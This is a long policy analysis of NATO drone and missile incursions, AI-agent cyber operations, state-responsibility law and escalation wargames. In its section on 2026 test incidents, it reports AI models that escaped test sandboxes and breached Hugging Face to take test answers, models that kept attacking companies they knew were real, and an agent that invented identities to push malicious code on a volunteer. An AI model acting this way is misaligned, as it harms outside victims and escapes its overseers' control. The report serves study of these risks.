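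Poland, Lithuania and Ukraine went further, calling the incursion a "deliberate and coordinated strike". Van den Berg and Stijnman (2025) argue this view most fully in *Testing the Threshold*, a paper for the Dutch Clingendael Institute. They think it unlikely that so many drones entered Poland by accident, and note that many carried extra fuel tanks instead of explosives. They suggest that Russia may have wanted to learn how NATO's radars and decision-makers react, expose disagreement among the allies, or draw air defences away from other places.

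Part of their argument is circular. They reason that Russian planners must have expected to gain from the operation because it was approved, but the dispute is about whether anyone approved an operation against Poland. The lack of explosives is also ambiguous. An unarmed drone is a sensible choice for a test, but Russia regularly sends unarmed decoys into Ukraine as well.

Russia denied targeting Poland and implied that its drones could not fly that far, but the wreckage made the claim about range hard to believe. The head of the Belarusian general staff gave a more plausible explanation, saying that Russian and Ukrainian jamming had sent the drones off course. He said Belarus had shot down some of them and exchanged information with Poland and Lithuania. President Trump said the incursion "could have been a mistake".

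Jamming can divert many drones at once, so 21 strays need not mean 21 separate errors. This weakens the argument based on the number of drones, but an explanation based on jamming must also account for why this night was so different from all the others on which Russia had attacked western Ukraine. Deliberate action seems more likely than accident, though nobody has published an order or other direct evidence of intent.

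Later that month, three Russian MiG-31 fighters spent 12 minutes in Estonian airspace, and Estonia also asked for consultations. NATO aircraft did not fire on the fighters, although the alliance had shot down Russian drones within the previous two weeks. The fighters were only passing through, which partly explains the different response, but shooting one down would also probably have killed its crew.

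### Stray drones and cruise missiles in 2026

Events in the spring of 2026 made it more plausible that drones could cross borders by accident. Ukraine was attacking Russian oil ports on the Baltic, and some of its drones strayed into Lithuania, Latvia, Estonia and Finland, probably because of Russian jamming. One hit the chimney of an Estonian power station. Another apparently exploded at an oil storage site in Latvia, and the Latvian defence minister resigned. On 19 May, a Romanian F-16 shot down a suspected Ukrainian drone over Estonia. The Baltic governments blamed Russia and said that Ukraine had a right to defend itself.

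These stray drones mostly arrived one or two at a time, which makes the 21 drones over Poland look more unusual. They also left little doubt about intent, since the Estonian government could be fairly sure that a drone was Ukrainian and that Ukraine had not meant to send it there.

In the most serious recent incident, on 20 November 2026, three Russian weapons came down in south-eastern Poland during a mass attack on Ukraine, causing no casualties or damage. The first reports described two missiles and a drone, but according to Semblen's *Three Russian missiles hit Poland; no-fly zone planned*, Polish prosecutors later identified all three as cruise missiles. YAC News' *Russian missiles hit Poland again, Tusk rejects any accident* (2026) reports that an armed missile of the same type had exploded in Poland four months earlier.

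Tusk called the incident a deliberate provocation, while Trump again called it a mistake. One missile fell about 35 kilometres from an exercise in which troops from nine countries were preparing for a possible postwar mission in Ukraine. Several defence ministers were visiting that day. The timing is suspicious, but Russia fired large numbers of missiles at Ukraine the same day, so a stray is possible.

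Poland did not ask for Article 4 consultations this time. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, also judged the incident deliberate. NV's *Kremlin seeks to normalize attacks* (2026) reports the institute's warning that NATO risks raising its real threshold for a response if it does not use its procedures for collective action.

### Changes to the rules on shooting down drones

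Since 2004, NATO fighters had patrolled the Baltic states mainly to identify and escort Russian military aircraft. In June 2026, the allies wanted NATO's top commander to have more freedom to shoot down drones by their July summit in Ankara (European Pravda, *ЗМІ*, 2026). At the summit, Lithuania's president, Gitanas Nausėda, announced that the patrols would become an air defence mission (Jakučionis, *NATO is turning Baltic air policing mission into air defence mission*, 2026).

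The new mission lets fighter crews destroy drones and other airborne threats. InternetUA's *Винищувачі НАТО отримали дозвіл збивати повітряні цілі* (2026) reports that Nausėda called escorting intruders a peacetime practice and said the situation was no longer entirely peaceful. The change took effect in August, according to Daily Baltic's *NATO shifted Baltic air policing to air defence mission in August* (2026). In September, Italian fighters shot down a drone over Lithuania for the first time. The drone was probably Russian. But the Romanian pilot over Estonia had fired in May, under the old mission, so the new rules partly formalized what pilots were already doing.

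Even with permission to fire, pilots may hold back or fail to destroy a drone. In September 2025, Romanian pilots had permission to shoot down a Russian drone but decided not to because the wreckage might have hurt someone. Daily Baltic's *NATO jets fail twice to shoot down drone over Lithuania* (2026) describes a similar case from 11 November 2026. NATO fighters found a drone near Kaunas but held their fire over the city. They later tried twice to destroy it and failed, and people on the ground found the remains of a missile. A military official thought the drone might have strayed from a Ukrainian attack on Russia.

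Van den Berg and Stijnman put the price of the drones that entered Poland at $10,000 to $70,000 each, while the missiles that NATO fires at them can cost more than a million dollars. NATO countries are looking for cheaper methods. In February 2026, a Swedish patrol boat jammed a drone that a Russian intelligence ship had launched near a French aircraft carrier. On 5 November, NATO opened a marketplace to speed up purchases of counter-drone equipment (NATO, 2026). When a drone entered Latvia later that month, the Latvian military sent up an interceptor drone, which returned to its launch site (Cole, 2026, *Two NATO states sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets*).

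Shooting down an intruding drone is deterrence by denial, so it works whatever the sender intended, and if the drone was a stray, its owner loses only a machine. It works best over a government's own territory. On 1 December 2026, Rutte said that the allies still did not agree on whether to shoot down drones and missiles over Ukraine before they reach NATO airspace (B.T., *Nato-lande er uenige om nedskydning af droner over Ukraine*, 2026). Russia could take shooting them down there as a sign that NATO had entered the war, even if every target was heading for Poland.

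### How the aircraft were guided

Very little of this record concerns AI, because most of the drones and missiles followed a preset route or had a human pilot on the ground.

| Incident | Aircraft | Guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Strait of Hormuz, 2019 | Global Hawk | Mostly pre-programmed, with operators who could change its route |
| Black Sea, 2023 | MQ-9 Reaper | Remotely piloted |
| India and Pakistan, 2025 | Various, including Israeli-made Harops on the Indian side | Mixed; a Harop can follow an operator's commands or home in on a radar by itself |
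| Russian air bases, 2025 | Small multi-rotor drones | Remotely piloted, with AI as a backup, according to Ukraine |
| Poland, September 2025 | Probably Gerberas, cheap foam and plywood drones | Probably pre-programmed |
| Baltic states, spring 2026 | Ukrainian long-range drones | Probably pre-programmed |
| Poland, November 2026 | Cruise missiles | Pre-programmed |

The attack on the Russian bombers comes closest to AI-guided action. Ukraine's security service said that pilots steered the drones over mobile phone networks and that software could take over and finish the attack if a drone lost its signal. Even there, people had chosen the targets months in advance, and Ukraine claimed responsibility, so nobody had to wonder whether the drones had acted without orders.

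The incidents show how governments treat aircraft without crews, but they are much weaker evidence of how governments would treat a machine that chose its own target. Drones that strayed off course are the nearest equivalent, since nobody intended them to go where they went. Investigators can often explain why a drone strayed by examining the wreckage and finding out who was jamming signals at the time, but that kind of evidence may not explain why an AI system chose its target.

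### Restraint or erosion

Governments find restraint easier when only a drone is lost, as with the Global Hawk and the Reaper. But the absence of deaths is clearly not the only cause of restraint, because governments also hold back when people die. In November 2022, a missile killed two people in the Polish village of Przewodów. Poland and its allies waited for evidence, which pointed to a stray Ukrainian air-defence missile, and nobody retaliated. In 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian bomber and one of its crew died. Russia responded with economic sanctions.

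Erosion is more plausible when drones enter another state's airspace. Van den Berg and Stijnman warn that repeated incursions can create a new norm, and that defenders who get used to dummy drones may fail to recognise a real attack. Poland's responses appear to support this, since it sought consultations over unarmed drones in 2025 but not over cruise missiles in 2026. A less worrying explanation is that Eastern Sentry already existed, and another meeting would have added little and caused a public argument with Trump about whether Russia had made a mistake.

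NATO now shoots at intruding drones more readily than it did in 2024, but its threshold for a political response seems to have risen. Treating incursions as routine air defence work makes the alliance less likely to overreact to a stray drone, but it may also make it slow to notice when the incursions stop being routine.

Counting incursions will not settle the argument, because the number of strays depends on how many drones are launched. For example, if Russia launches 4,000 drones a month at Ukraine and one in 1,000 strays into a NATO country, there will be four incursions. If it launches 8,000, there will be about eight, even if nobody's intentions have changed. But if those 8,000 launches produce 16 incursions, the rate has doubled, and something else must have changed, such as the routes, the jamming or the orders. Incursions by Ukrainian drones in the Baltic region also need to be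 measured against the number launched.

The depth and payload of incursions test the erosion reading better than their frequency does. If that reading is right, later incursions should go further, carry more explosives or come closer to important targets. The evidence so far is mixed. None of the 2026 incidents described here involved anything like 21 drones at once, but cruise missiles are much more dangerous than foam decoys. Timing could also help separate accidents from deliberate acts. One missile near a visiting minister may be a coincidence, but repeated incidents on politically convenient days would suggest intent.

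Comparing what follows firm and weak responses would also help. Erosion implies that shooting drones down should make the next incursion less likely, or at least less ambitious. A Russian drone entered Romania three days after NATO's fighters fired over Poland, and the MiG-31s flew into Estonia the following week, so there was no immediate effect. But two incidents are far too few to show that force doesn't work, and Russia may have planned one or both before it knew how NATO would respond.

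The treatment of crewed aircraft may be the clearest test. Attacks on drones can become common while pilots remain safe if leaders see the presence of a crew as a real limit, but if that limit is eroding, similar treatment should spread to crewed aircraft. There are already some warning signs. In September 2022, before the Reaper incident, a Russian fighter released a missile near a British surveillance plane, and Britain publicly accepted Russia's explanation of a technical malfunction. Four years later, Euronews' *NATO 'committed and ready' after shooting down drone over Lithuania* (2026) carried a headline saying that Denmark had protested after a Russian warship fired flares at a helicopter. The British case came before most of the drone incidents, so it cannot have resulted from them, and a few such encounters do not make a trend. A steady rise in these encounters while drone losses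 go unanswered would be much better evidence of erosion than another stray drone.

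## Cyber operations carried out by AI agents

AI played little part in the drone incidents, but it carried out most of the work in several cyber operations that became public in 2025 and 2026. In some, people gave an AI agent its targets. In others, agents being tested broke into real organisations' systems. Governments have treated the test incidents mainly as a matter for regulators, partly because the operators admitted to them.

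### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, the American developer of the AI model Claude, detected hackers using its programming tool, Claude Code, to break into organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The company confirmed a handful of successful intrusions and attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

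Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. It looked for weaknesses in the targets' networks, got in, and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. In one example, a person needed two to ten minutes to review what had taken the agent one to four hours. But people chose the targets, and they decided when to move from studying a network to breaking into it and which data to take. Anthropic counted perhaps four to six such decisions in each campaign.

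The 80 to 90 per cent figure measures labour and doesn't show who was responsible. A commander who gives six orders and leaves the rest to an army is still responsible for the attack, so there was no intent gap. But there was some room for misjudgment, because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes reported passwords that didn't work. In a crisis, a government relying on such reports could wrongly think it had access to an enemy network.

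The day after the disclosure, China's foreign ministry spokesman, Lin Jian, said he was not familiar with the report and objected to "accusations made without evidence". According to *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025), a New York Times article carried by The Star, Anthropic had not explained how it identified the hackers and had not named the targets. The company had better evidence than any single victim because it could see how the hackers used its product, but outsiders could not check that evidence.

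Even if nobody had disputed the attribution, the campaign would not have crossed any of the thresholds described earlier. States routinely spy on each other, international law does not prohibit spying as such, and nobody reported any destruction. Anthropic banned the accounts, warned the targets and worked with the authorities. This response resembles persistent engagement more than deterrence, except that a private company did most of it.

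### Cases from Ukraine and elsewhere

In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team had reported a simpler case, in which malware aimed at government officials used a language model to write its commands. The team linked the malware, with moderate confidence, to a hacking group that Western governments identify as part of Russian military intelligence. The attackers had written the model's prompts in advance, so this was closer to AI assistance than to an AI agent pursuing a goal.

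Since then, attackers have handed more of the work to AI. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a shift from basic prompting to systems of several autonomous agents. In November 2026 the group reported what it called the first fully automated AI cyberattack and attributed it to Russian-speaking hackers. Such tools are faster but less stealthy, and they leave a lot of evidence behind (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). That evidence helps investigators work out what the software did, but it is less useful for finding out who the hackers worked for. The fact that they spoke Russian does not show that they worked for the Russian government.

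The skill behind an intrusion used to be a better clue to who carried it out, because investigators could reason that only a few intelligence agencies had the staff for a large, complicated one. Townsend (2026), in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*, reports that both criminals and state-sponsored groups now use AI to automate their attacks and run more of them. If a criminal group can do what once took a government agency, a victim that infers a state's involvement from the skill involved will sometimes accuse the wrong party.

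### Test incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI

AI developers test how well their models can hack, usually with some safeguards switched off to measure the models' full ability. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that during one of these tests in July 2026, several of its models, including one it never meant to release, escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and took the answers to the test from its production database.

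OpenAI described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test. It later found that they had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other online services, and a few more accounts during other tests. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, and no competitor or foreign government stood to gain from it. The models' aim was trivial, but an investigator who saw only the break-in could reasonably have suspected a capable enemy.

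The disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The test instructions said that everything was simulated and that there was no internet access, but the models did have internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular.

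One of the three models involved kept attacking a company after its written reasoning had identified the company as real. Another published harmful code that ran on 15 outside systems, including one at a security firm it had never targeted. The third identified its target as real and stopped. The earliest incident occurred in April. Anthropic had contacted two of the three victims by the end of July, and neither had noticed anything.

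Meta disclosed a similar incident in August. Its Muse Spark 1.1 model reached the internet from a test environment and hacked an outside service. Engadget's *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service* reports that Meta's spokesman blamed a configuration error by Irregular.

The *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise in July. AISI had deliberately left internet access on. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent invented several identities and used them to press a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

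The phrase "harm nobody ordered" only partly fits this case, because the testers had ordered the agents to hack something and the agents hacked the wrong thing. The closest military comparison is a missile test in which the missile leaves the range. An agent that entered a foreign network while doing office work would be a clearer example of harm nobody ordered, and a more worrying one.

The agents' false beliefs explain only part of what happened. Anthropic stresses that it had wrongly told its models they were in a simulation, but one carried on after recognising a real target. AISI could not say for certain when its agents understood that they were acting in the real world, and described its early findings as mixed.

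The incidents also show that it is hard to estimate how often AI agents take unauthorised actions. Anthropic found unauthorised access in about one run in 23,500, while AISI found unsanctioned actions in about one in 12, under very different conditions. AISI's exercise was hard, and some of its runs wrongly implied that the agent could not succeed within the rules. A victim trying to infer intent, as in the earlier example, needs to know how often its rival's machines malfunction, but for AI agents that rate may vary a thousandfold with instructions and settings that the victim never sees.

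### Regulatory matter or security crisis

Official reactions to the test incidents have mostly concerned paperwork, fines and the power to shut models down. No government appears to have called any of these incidents an attack by another state.

The European Commission has gone furthest. In October 2026 its AI Office, which enforces the European Union's main law on AI, the AI Act, sent formal requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the office had found the companies' voluntarily submitted documents insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said that such requests covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models.

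*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December 2026 or slip to January. The European Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales.

The AI Act also has a category gap. It exempts research, which makes sense if research stays in the laboratory, but these models escaped during research. Some lawyers think the exemption puts the incidents beyond the Commission's reach, while Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk.

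On 23 July 2026, two members of the US House of Representatives introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, citing the OpenAI incident as an example. The bill would require large developers to be able to throttle or shut down their most powerful models if the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered it. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, developers would have to report only certain events, such as 10 or more deaths, $100 million in damage or a loss of control, and only if these happened outside structured testing. On that wording, OpenAI would not have had to report the breach that the sponsors cited.

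Meta's disclosure prompted a letter to its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published by Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026). The letter questioned how the company contains its models and how it approves tests with reduced safeguards. Much of the detailed investigation has gone to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI and AISI both planned reviews with METR, and Anthropic agreed to give it wide access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks.

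This calm response is encouraging, but the circumstances were about as favourable as possible. The operators were American companies and an agency of an allied government. They identified themselves, and Anthropic told victims who had not known that anything was wrong. The harm was limited, and a regulator could contact those responsible.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its models as the cause five days later. If the victim had been a defence ministry, the agent had belonged to a laboratory in a rival state, and the laboratory had said nothing, the ministry would have had evidence of a very skilled intrusion but no explanation for it. No government faced that situation in the 2026 incidents, so they offer no evidence of how one would behave.

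### Attribution in layers

When an AI agent carries out a cyber operation, investigators have to establish which system acted, who operated it, whether a state directed the operator, and whether anyone ordered the act. Answering one of these questions may not answer the others. With a crewed aircraft, identifying who carried out the act usually resolves most of the uncertainty about responsibility.

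Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events and quickly concluded that an autonomous agent was responsible for the breach, but could not tell which model powered it. Knowing the model would not have identified the operator, since a Chinese hacking group, Anthropic and the British government have all run Claude models that broke into systems or tried to.

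Identifying the model behind an agent still helps investigators when a company hosts that model. Baldoni (2026), in *Fighting AI with AI*, points out that the host may be able to monitor, restrict or stop the agent, which no government can do directly. The host also has records of who paid for the service and what they asked for. If the attackers download a model and run it on their own machines, investigators do not have those records.

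Operators can be hard to find when a few people run many agents. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) describes Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. It soon had more than 1.5 million agent accounts, run by about 17,000 people. A security lapse then exposed 1.5 million authentication tokens, which let software use an account. Anyone who copied a token could presumably have acted in the agent's name, so even an agent with a known owner may have been working for somebody else.

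AI has the least effect on determining whether a state directed the operator, which is mostly a question about people. Investigators still need evidence from intercepted messages, payments or informants. A newer question is whether anyone ordered the act. Baldoni wants investigators to distinguish between deliberate orders, unexpected behaviour by the agent, and malfunction or hijacking.

| Event | System | Operator | State direction | Act ordered? |
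|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Claude Code | A group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 | China, according to Anthropic; China rejects the accusation | Yes |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | OpenAI models, unidentified at first | OpenAI | None reported | No |
| AISI test, 2026 | Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | A British government body | The state ran the test but did not direct the harmful acts | No |
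| Automated attack that Google reported in 2026 | An agent system | Russian-speaking hackers | Unclear | Presumably |

AI agents can leave better evidence of intent than drones do. A drone's wreckage may show where it was going, but the record of an agent's run can include its instructions and the reasoning it wrote down before each step. Anthropic used such records to explain why its models attacked the companies they did. However, whoever holds the records decides what to release. Anthropic planned to release one lightly redacted transcript and withheld the rest to protect the victims, which is reasonable, but a hostile government could give the same reason for withholding everything, or it could forge a transcript. The reasoning a model writes down also does not always match what drove its behaviour.

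### State responsibility for AI agents

The rules on when a state is legally responsible for someone else's conduct come largely from articles that the UN's International Law Commission, a body of legal experts, adopted in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but courts regard many of them as customary law. A state commits a wrongful act if conduct legally attributable to it breaches one of its obligations. The articles do not generally require intent to cause harm, although some obligations do. An AI agent has no legal personality, so lawyers look at the people and organisations that deployed it.

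The simplest case is an agent that a government body runs. A state is responsible for the conduct of its own organs even when they exceed their authority or disobey orders. A government can't escape responsibility for a soldier's actions by showing that he broke the rules, and it would be odd if it could do so for software. On this reasoning, the AISI incident is the only one of the 2026 test incidents in which the conduct was probably attributable to a state. For Britain to have broken international law, the conduct must also have breached one of its obligations, and a failed attempt to insert code into a software project probably doesn't qualify. Governments disagree about whether merely entering a foreign network violates sovereignty, and Britain has long argued that no specific rule forbids it.

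Contractors are a harder case, as in the earlier example of the defence ministry's contractor whose agent halted a foreign port without an order. If the ministry's country has given the contractor governmental powers by law, such as the power to conduct cyber operations, the contractor counts as part of the state for that work, and the state is responsible even if the contractor exceeded its instructions.

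Most contractors only sell a service. The state is responsible for their conduct if it instructed, directed or controlled that conduct. When a contractor goes beyond its instructions, the state's responsibility depends, under the commission's commentary, on whether the conduct was incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it. If the ministry ordered the contractor to break into the port's network and copy its records, and the agent crashed the cranes while doing so, the crash looks incidental. If the ministry ordered a test of its own computers and the agent got into the port's network, the agent's conduct clearly went beyond the mission, and the ministry has a good defence.

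A state can also be responsible for acts it controls, but the required degree of control is high. In the *Nicaragua* case, the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped rebels, yet it did not attribute their abuses to the United States. That would have required "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses occurred. This test is hard to apply to an agent that nobody steers step by step. A ministry has something like effective control if it watches its contractor's agent in real time and can stop it, but not if it pays the contractor without monitoring the work. Governments could therefore avoid responsibility by supervising their contractors less.

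Usually only the laboratory is responsible for a private laboratory's agent, at least in this branch of law. The United States did not instruct OpenAI's models to enter Hugging Face. It has considerable power over such companies. Csernatoni and Pawlak describe an American export-control order, in force in July 2026, that required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two of its models, which in effect disabled them for all customers. But being able to regulate a company does not mean that the government controls a particular intrusion.

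The laboratory's home state can still be at fault for failing to act. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, after mines in Albanian waters damaged two British warships, the court held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate other states' rights. Governments dispute how far this duty applies to computer networks. Because the duty depends on knowledge, a state could plausibly plead ignorance the first time a laboratory's agent escaped, but that plea is weaker after several public disclosures in one summer. A state can also make private conduct its own by adopting it, as Iran did when its leaders endorsed the seizure of the American embassy in 1979.

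A victim's legal options depend on whether a state is responsible for the operation. If one is, the victim can demand that it stop and pay for the damage. The victim can also take countermeasures, which are acts short of force that would otherwise be illegal. If only a private laboratory is to blame, countermeasures against its home state are illegal. A victim that takes them because it wrongly blamed the state has broken the law, even if it acted in good faith.

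It was easier to hold a state responsible for NotPetya than it would be for a stray AI agent, because Russia's military intelligence service had released NotPetya itself. But a victim could still call a ministry reckless for releasing a poorly tested agent on foreign networks, as the White House called Russia reckless over NotPetya.

### American policy in 2026

The United States is preparing to use more agents itself. On 6 March 2026 the White House released President Trump's *Cyber Strategy for America*. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* quotes the strategy's commitment to "rapidly adopt and promote agentic AI" to expand network defence and disruption. Disruption means interfering with an adversary's systems, so the government has said publicly that it wants AI agents for offensive work as well. That commitment fits persistent engagement, but an adversary can't tell from it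 which acts by an agent the United States would consider an attack.

Baldoni writes that a presidential memorandum issued in August on transnational cyber-enabled crime allows vetted American companies to conduct specified kinds of cyber-surveillance against foreign criminal organisations, but requires the government to approve each operation in writing. He supports the principle that companies can supply the capability while public authorities keep the responsibility. He would also pre-authorise companies to take limited emergency measures on systems they control.

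An operation that Washington approves in writing would probably count legally as American conduct, because a company acting on a government's instructions is acting for the state. Other governments could then hold the United States to account. If the company's AI agent went beyond its instructions, the written approval would also show what Washington had authorised, provided Washington was willing to share it.

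The risk comes from the targets, because some criminal hackers work part-time for intelligence services or share servers with them. An American company watching a criminal group could find itself inside a foreign intelligence agency's network. The agency would have no way of knowing that the company was permitted only to watch criminals, and surveillance software looks much like the early stages of an attack to the people who discover it.

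### Whether AI agents make escalation more likely

Just Security's article summarises a 2026 study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American research group, on what its researchers call highly autonomous cyber-capable agents. These systems could run an entire campaign of the kind that now takes tens of experienced hackers several months and costs at least a million dollars. The researchers thought such systems might be technically feasible before the end of the decade. The agents in the summer's test incidents fell short of this definition because they worked over days, but they also worked without human help.

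The researchers accept that decades of cyber operations between rival states have rarely caused serious escalation, partly because people calibrated the operations carefully and could pause, redirect or abort them. They do not predict that cyber attacks will routinely lead to war, but they worry about rarer events. Agents would make attacks on military systems more frequent and more effective, and would fail in ways that people understand less well. If an operation spread too far, or if a nuclear-armed state mistook it for an attack on its nuclear command system, a crisis could begin before anyone had explained what had happened.

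Other scholars, including Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan in *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* (2019), argue that cyber operations are poor tools for escalation. A government that wants to retaliate needs access to the right network, which can take months to gain, so the option may not exist when leaders want it. The effects are hard to predict and usually limited. Using a capability also tends to reveal it, which makes governments reluctant to use it merely as a gesture. Because cyber attacks do relatively little damage, the victim rarely has reason to respond with conventional military force.

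The war in Ukraine supports this view, at least for human hackers. Just Security cites research by Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, who found that Russian cyber operations became much cruder within weeks of the 2022 invasion, as the attackers used up what they had prepared. But the study's researchers infer from the same evidence that if the constraint was a shortage of skilled people, agents could remove much of it.

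AI agents most weaken Borghard and Lonergan's point about timing, because an agent that finds new ways into networks in hours could give leaders an option in the middle of a crisis. Revealing a capability also matters less if an agent can find another. Agents strengthen the point about unpredictable effects, since leaders who cannot foresee what their agent will do have good reason not to use it to send a carefully measured signal. The damage from most cyber attacks is limited mainly by what computers control, which has not changed much yet.

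AI agents could raise the risk of an accident by increasing the number of operations, even if each operation is no riskier. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state runs 20 operations a year against a rival, and that each has a 1 in 2,000 chance of straying into a network connected to nuclear forces. The chance of at least one such accident in a year is about 1 per cent. If agents let the state run 2,000 operations a year with the same error rate, the chance rises to about 63 per cent. Even if the agents' error rate were a tenth of people's, the chance would still be nearly 10 per cent.

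If an AI agent accidentally entered a rival's command network, that would not be a war, or even necessarily a crisis. The rival might never notice, just as the companies that Claude broke into did not. If it did notice, it could quietly remove the agent, or ask about it through an incident channel such as one between the United States and China. The past record of restraint is reassuring about deliberate operations, because it consists mostly of them. It includes very few cases in which one nuclear power found another's software in its command network and had to decide within hours whether anyone had put it there on purpose.

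## Wargames and survey experiments with people and language models

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the loss. When Turkey shot down a Russian bomber a month later, Russia retaliated. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) opens with this contrast, which suggests that the presence of a crew affects whether a state retaliates. But the two incidents differed in other ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the crew. Researchers have therefore invented crises in which they can change one detail and keep the rest the same. Military officers, ordinary citizens and, more recently, language models have made the decisions in these crises.

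### One shootdown, with and without a crew

Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, ran seven wargames in the autumn of 2017 with 28 players who had military experience. His first account, *Game of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2019), and the longer 2022 paper describe the same games, so they count as one experiment.

Each team of three to five players acted as an American planning cell at an air operations centre. In the scenario, a fictional state called Katunia had a territorial dispute with Dakastan, an American ally. A Katunian missile brought down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over Dakastan, and the wreckage fell in Katunia. Four teams read that the aircraft was a Predator drone. The other three read that it was an MC-12, a small crewed plane, and that the four people aboard had died. The teams then had 30 minutes to write a response plan for a senior commander.

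All three teams that lost a crew planned military strikes on Katunia, and two of them also sent forces across the border to recover the bodies. An Army colonel on one of these teams said, "The gloves are off." None of the four teams that lost a drone planned a strike. "We are not going to war over a Predator," one team concluded. Of these four, one moved later flights away from the border and asked diplomats to condemn the attack. Another threatened sanctions and assigned fighters to escort future drones. A third protested and raised its alert level, and the fourth flew a show of force near the disputed region.

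Lin-Greenberg does not claim that seven games allow statistical inference, but luck is not a very good explanation for the result. If three of the seven teams would have planned strikes whichever aircraft they lost, the chance that random assignment would give the crewed plane to exactly those three is 1 in 35. The crew probably mattered, but seven games are too few to estimate how much, or how often a team would go to war over the loss of a drone.

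The discussions help explain the difference. Players who had lost a drone joked about it ("Where do you bury the survivors?"), and nobody on their teams talked about punishing Katunia. But they worried more than Lin-Greenberg had expected that doing nothing would invite further attacks, perhaps on aircraft with people aboard. These officers looked for a response short of a strike.

The crewed version also involved four deaths and a more expensive aircraft, so the design did not isolate the effect of having a crew. Money probably made little difference, since the teams that lost the MC-12 never mentioned its price. To separate the crew from the deaths, Lin-Greenberg surveyed 158 American military officers about a similar shootdown. Some read about a drone, while others read about a pilot who died, was captured or was safely rescued. They chose from five responses, ranging from no action to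 a limited air strike on the missile site.

On average, the officers chose harsher responses to the loss of a crewed aircraft even when the pilot survived. This supports treating the presence of a crew as a limit in its own right, and suggests that President Marcos's remark about the death of a Filipino set a higher threshold than many officers would.

In 2019, the American military prepared to strike Iran after Iran shot down a Global Hawk drone. No team that lost a Predator in the drone games proposed anything as dangerous. The Global Hawk cost many times as much as a Predator, and the president's advisers had been arguing about Iran for months. A game that begins with a single shootdown leaves out that kind of history.

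### Equal damage from a cyber attack

In *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019), Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider gave Americans scenarios in which the means of attack varied but the effects did not. Respondents were less willing to support retaliation with force after a cyber attack, even when they judged the damage to be comparable.

NATO has tried to erase this distinction by comparing the impact of cyber attacks with that of conventional ones. The surveys suggest that voters would not automatically accept this comparison. A government that wanted to use force after a cyber attack closed a port for two days would have to persuade people who would have supported force more readily after a bombing. An attacker who understood this would have a reason to choose the cyber operation. But the public's reluctance also gives a leader room to hold back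 without looking weak.

Members of the public who answer surveys do not make the decisions in a war, and they have no intelligence briefings or allies to consult. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023) reports a wargame in which 580 players faced a crisis between nuclear-armed states, far more than in most games of this kind. The game varied whether a side had a way into its rival's nuclear command network and whether its own network was vulnerable.

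Players who feared for their own networks did not rush to use nuclear weapons first, which is mildly reassuring about how a government might react to finding foreign software in its command system. Players with access to the rival's network were more dangerous, because they were overconfident in that access and attacked the rival's nuclear forces more aggressively. Players with vulnerable networks were also more inclined to delegate launch authority in advance or automate it, which would make an accident more likely later.

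### Games with autonomous forces

The drones in Lin-Greenberg's games had human pilots on the ground. For its 2020 study of deterrence and "thinking machines", RAND ran a wargame in which the forces included AI and autonomous systems. The speed of those systems led to inadvertent escalation. This single exploratory game shows that such escalation can happen, but not how likely it is.

Players also changed their systems' level of autonomy to signal resolve. This would be harder in a real crisis, where an adversary cannot see a software setting. RAND also concluded that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones. This fits Lin-Greenberg's result, because a state that does not have to respond when it loses a drone shows little commitment by sending one.

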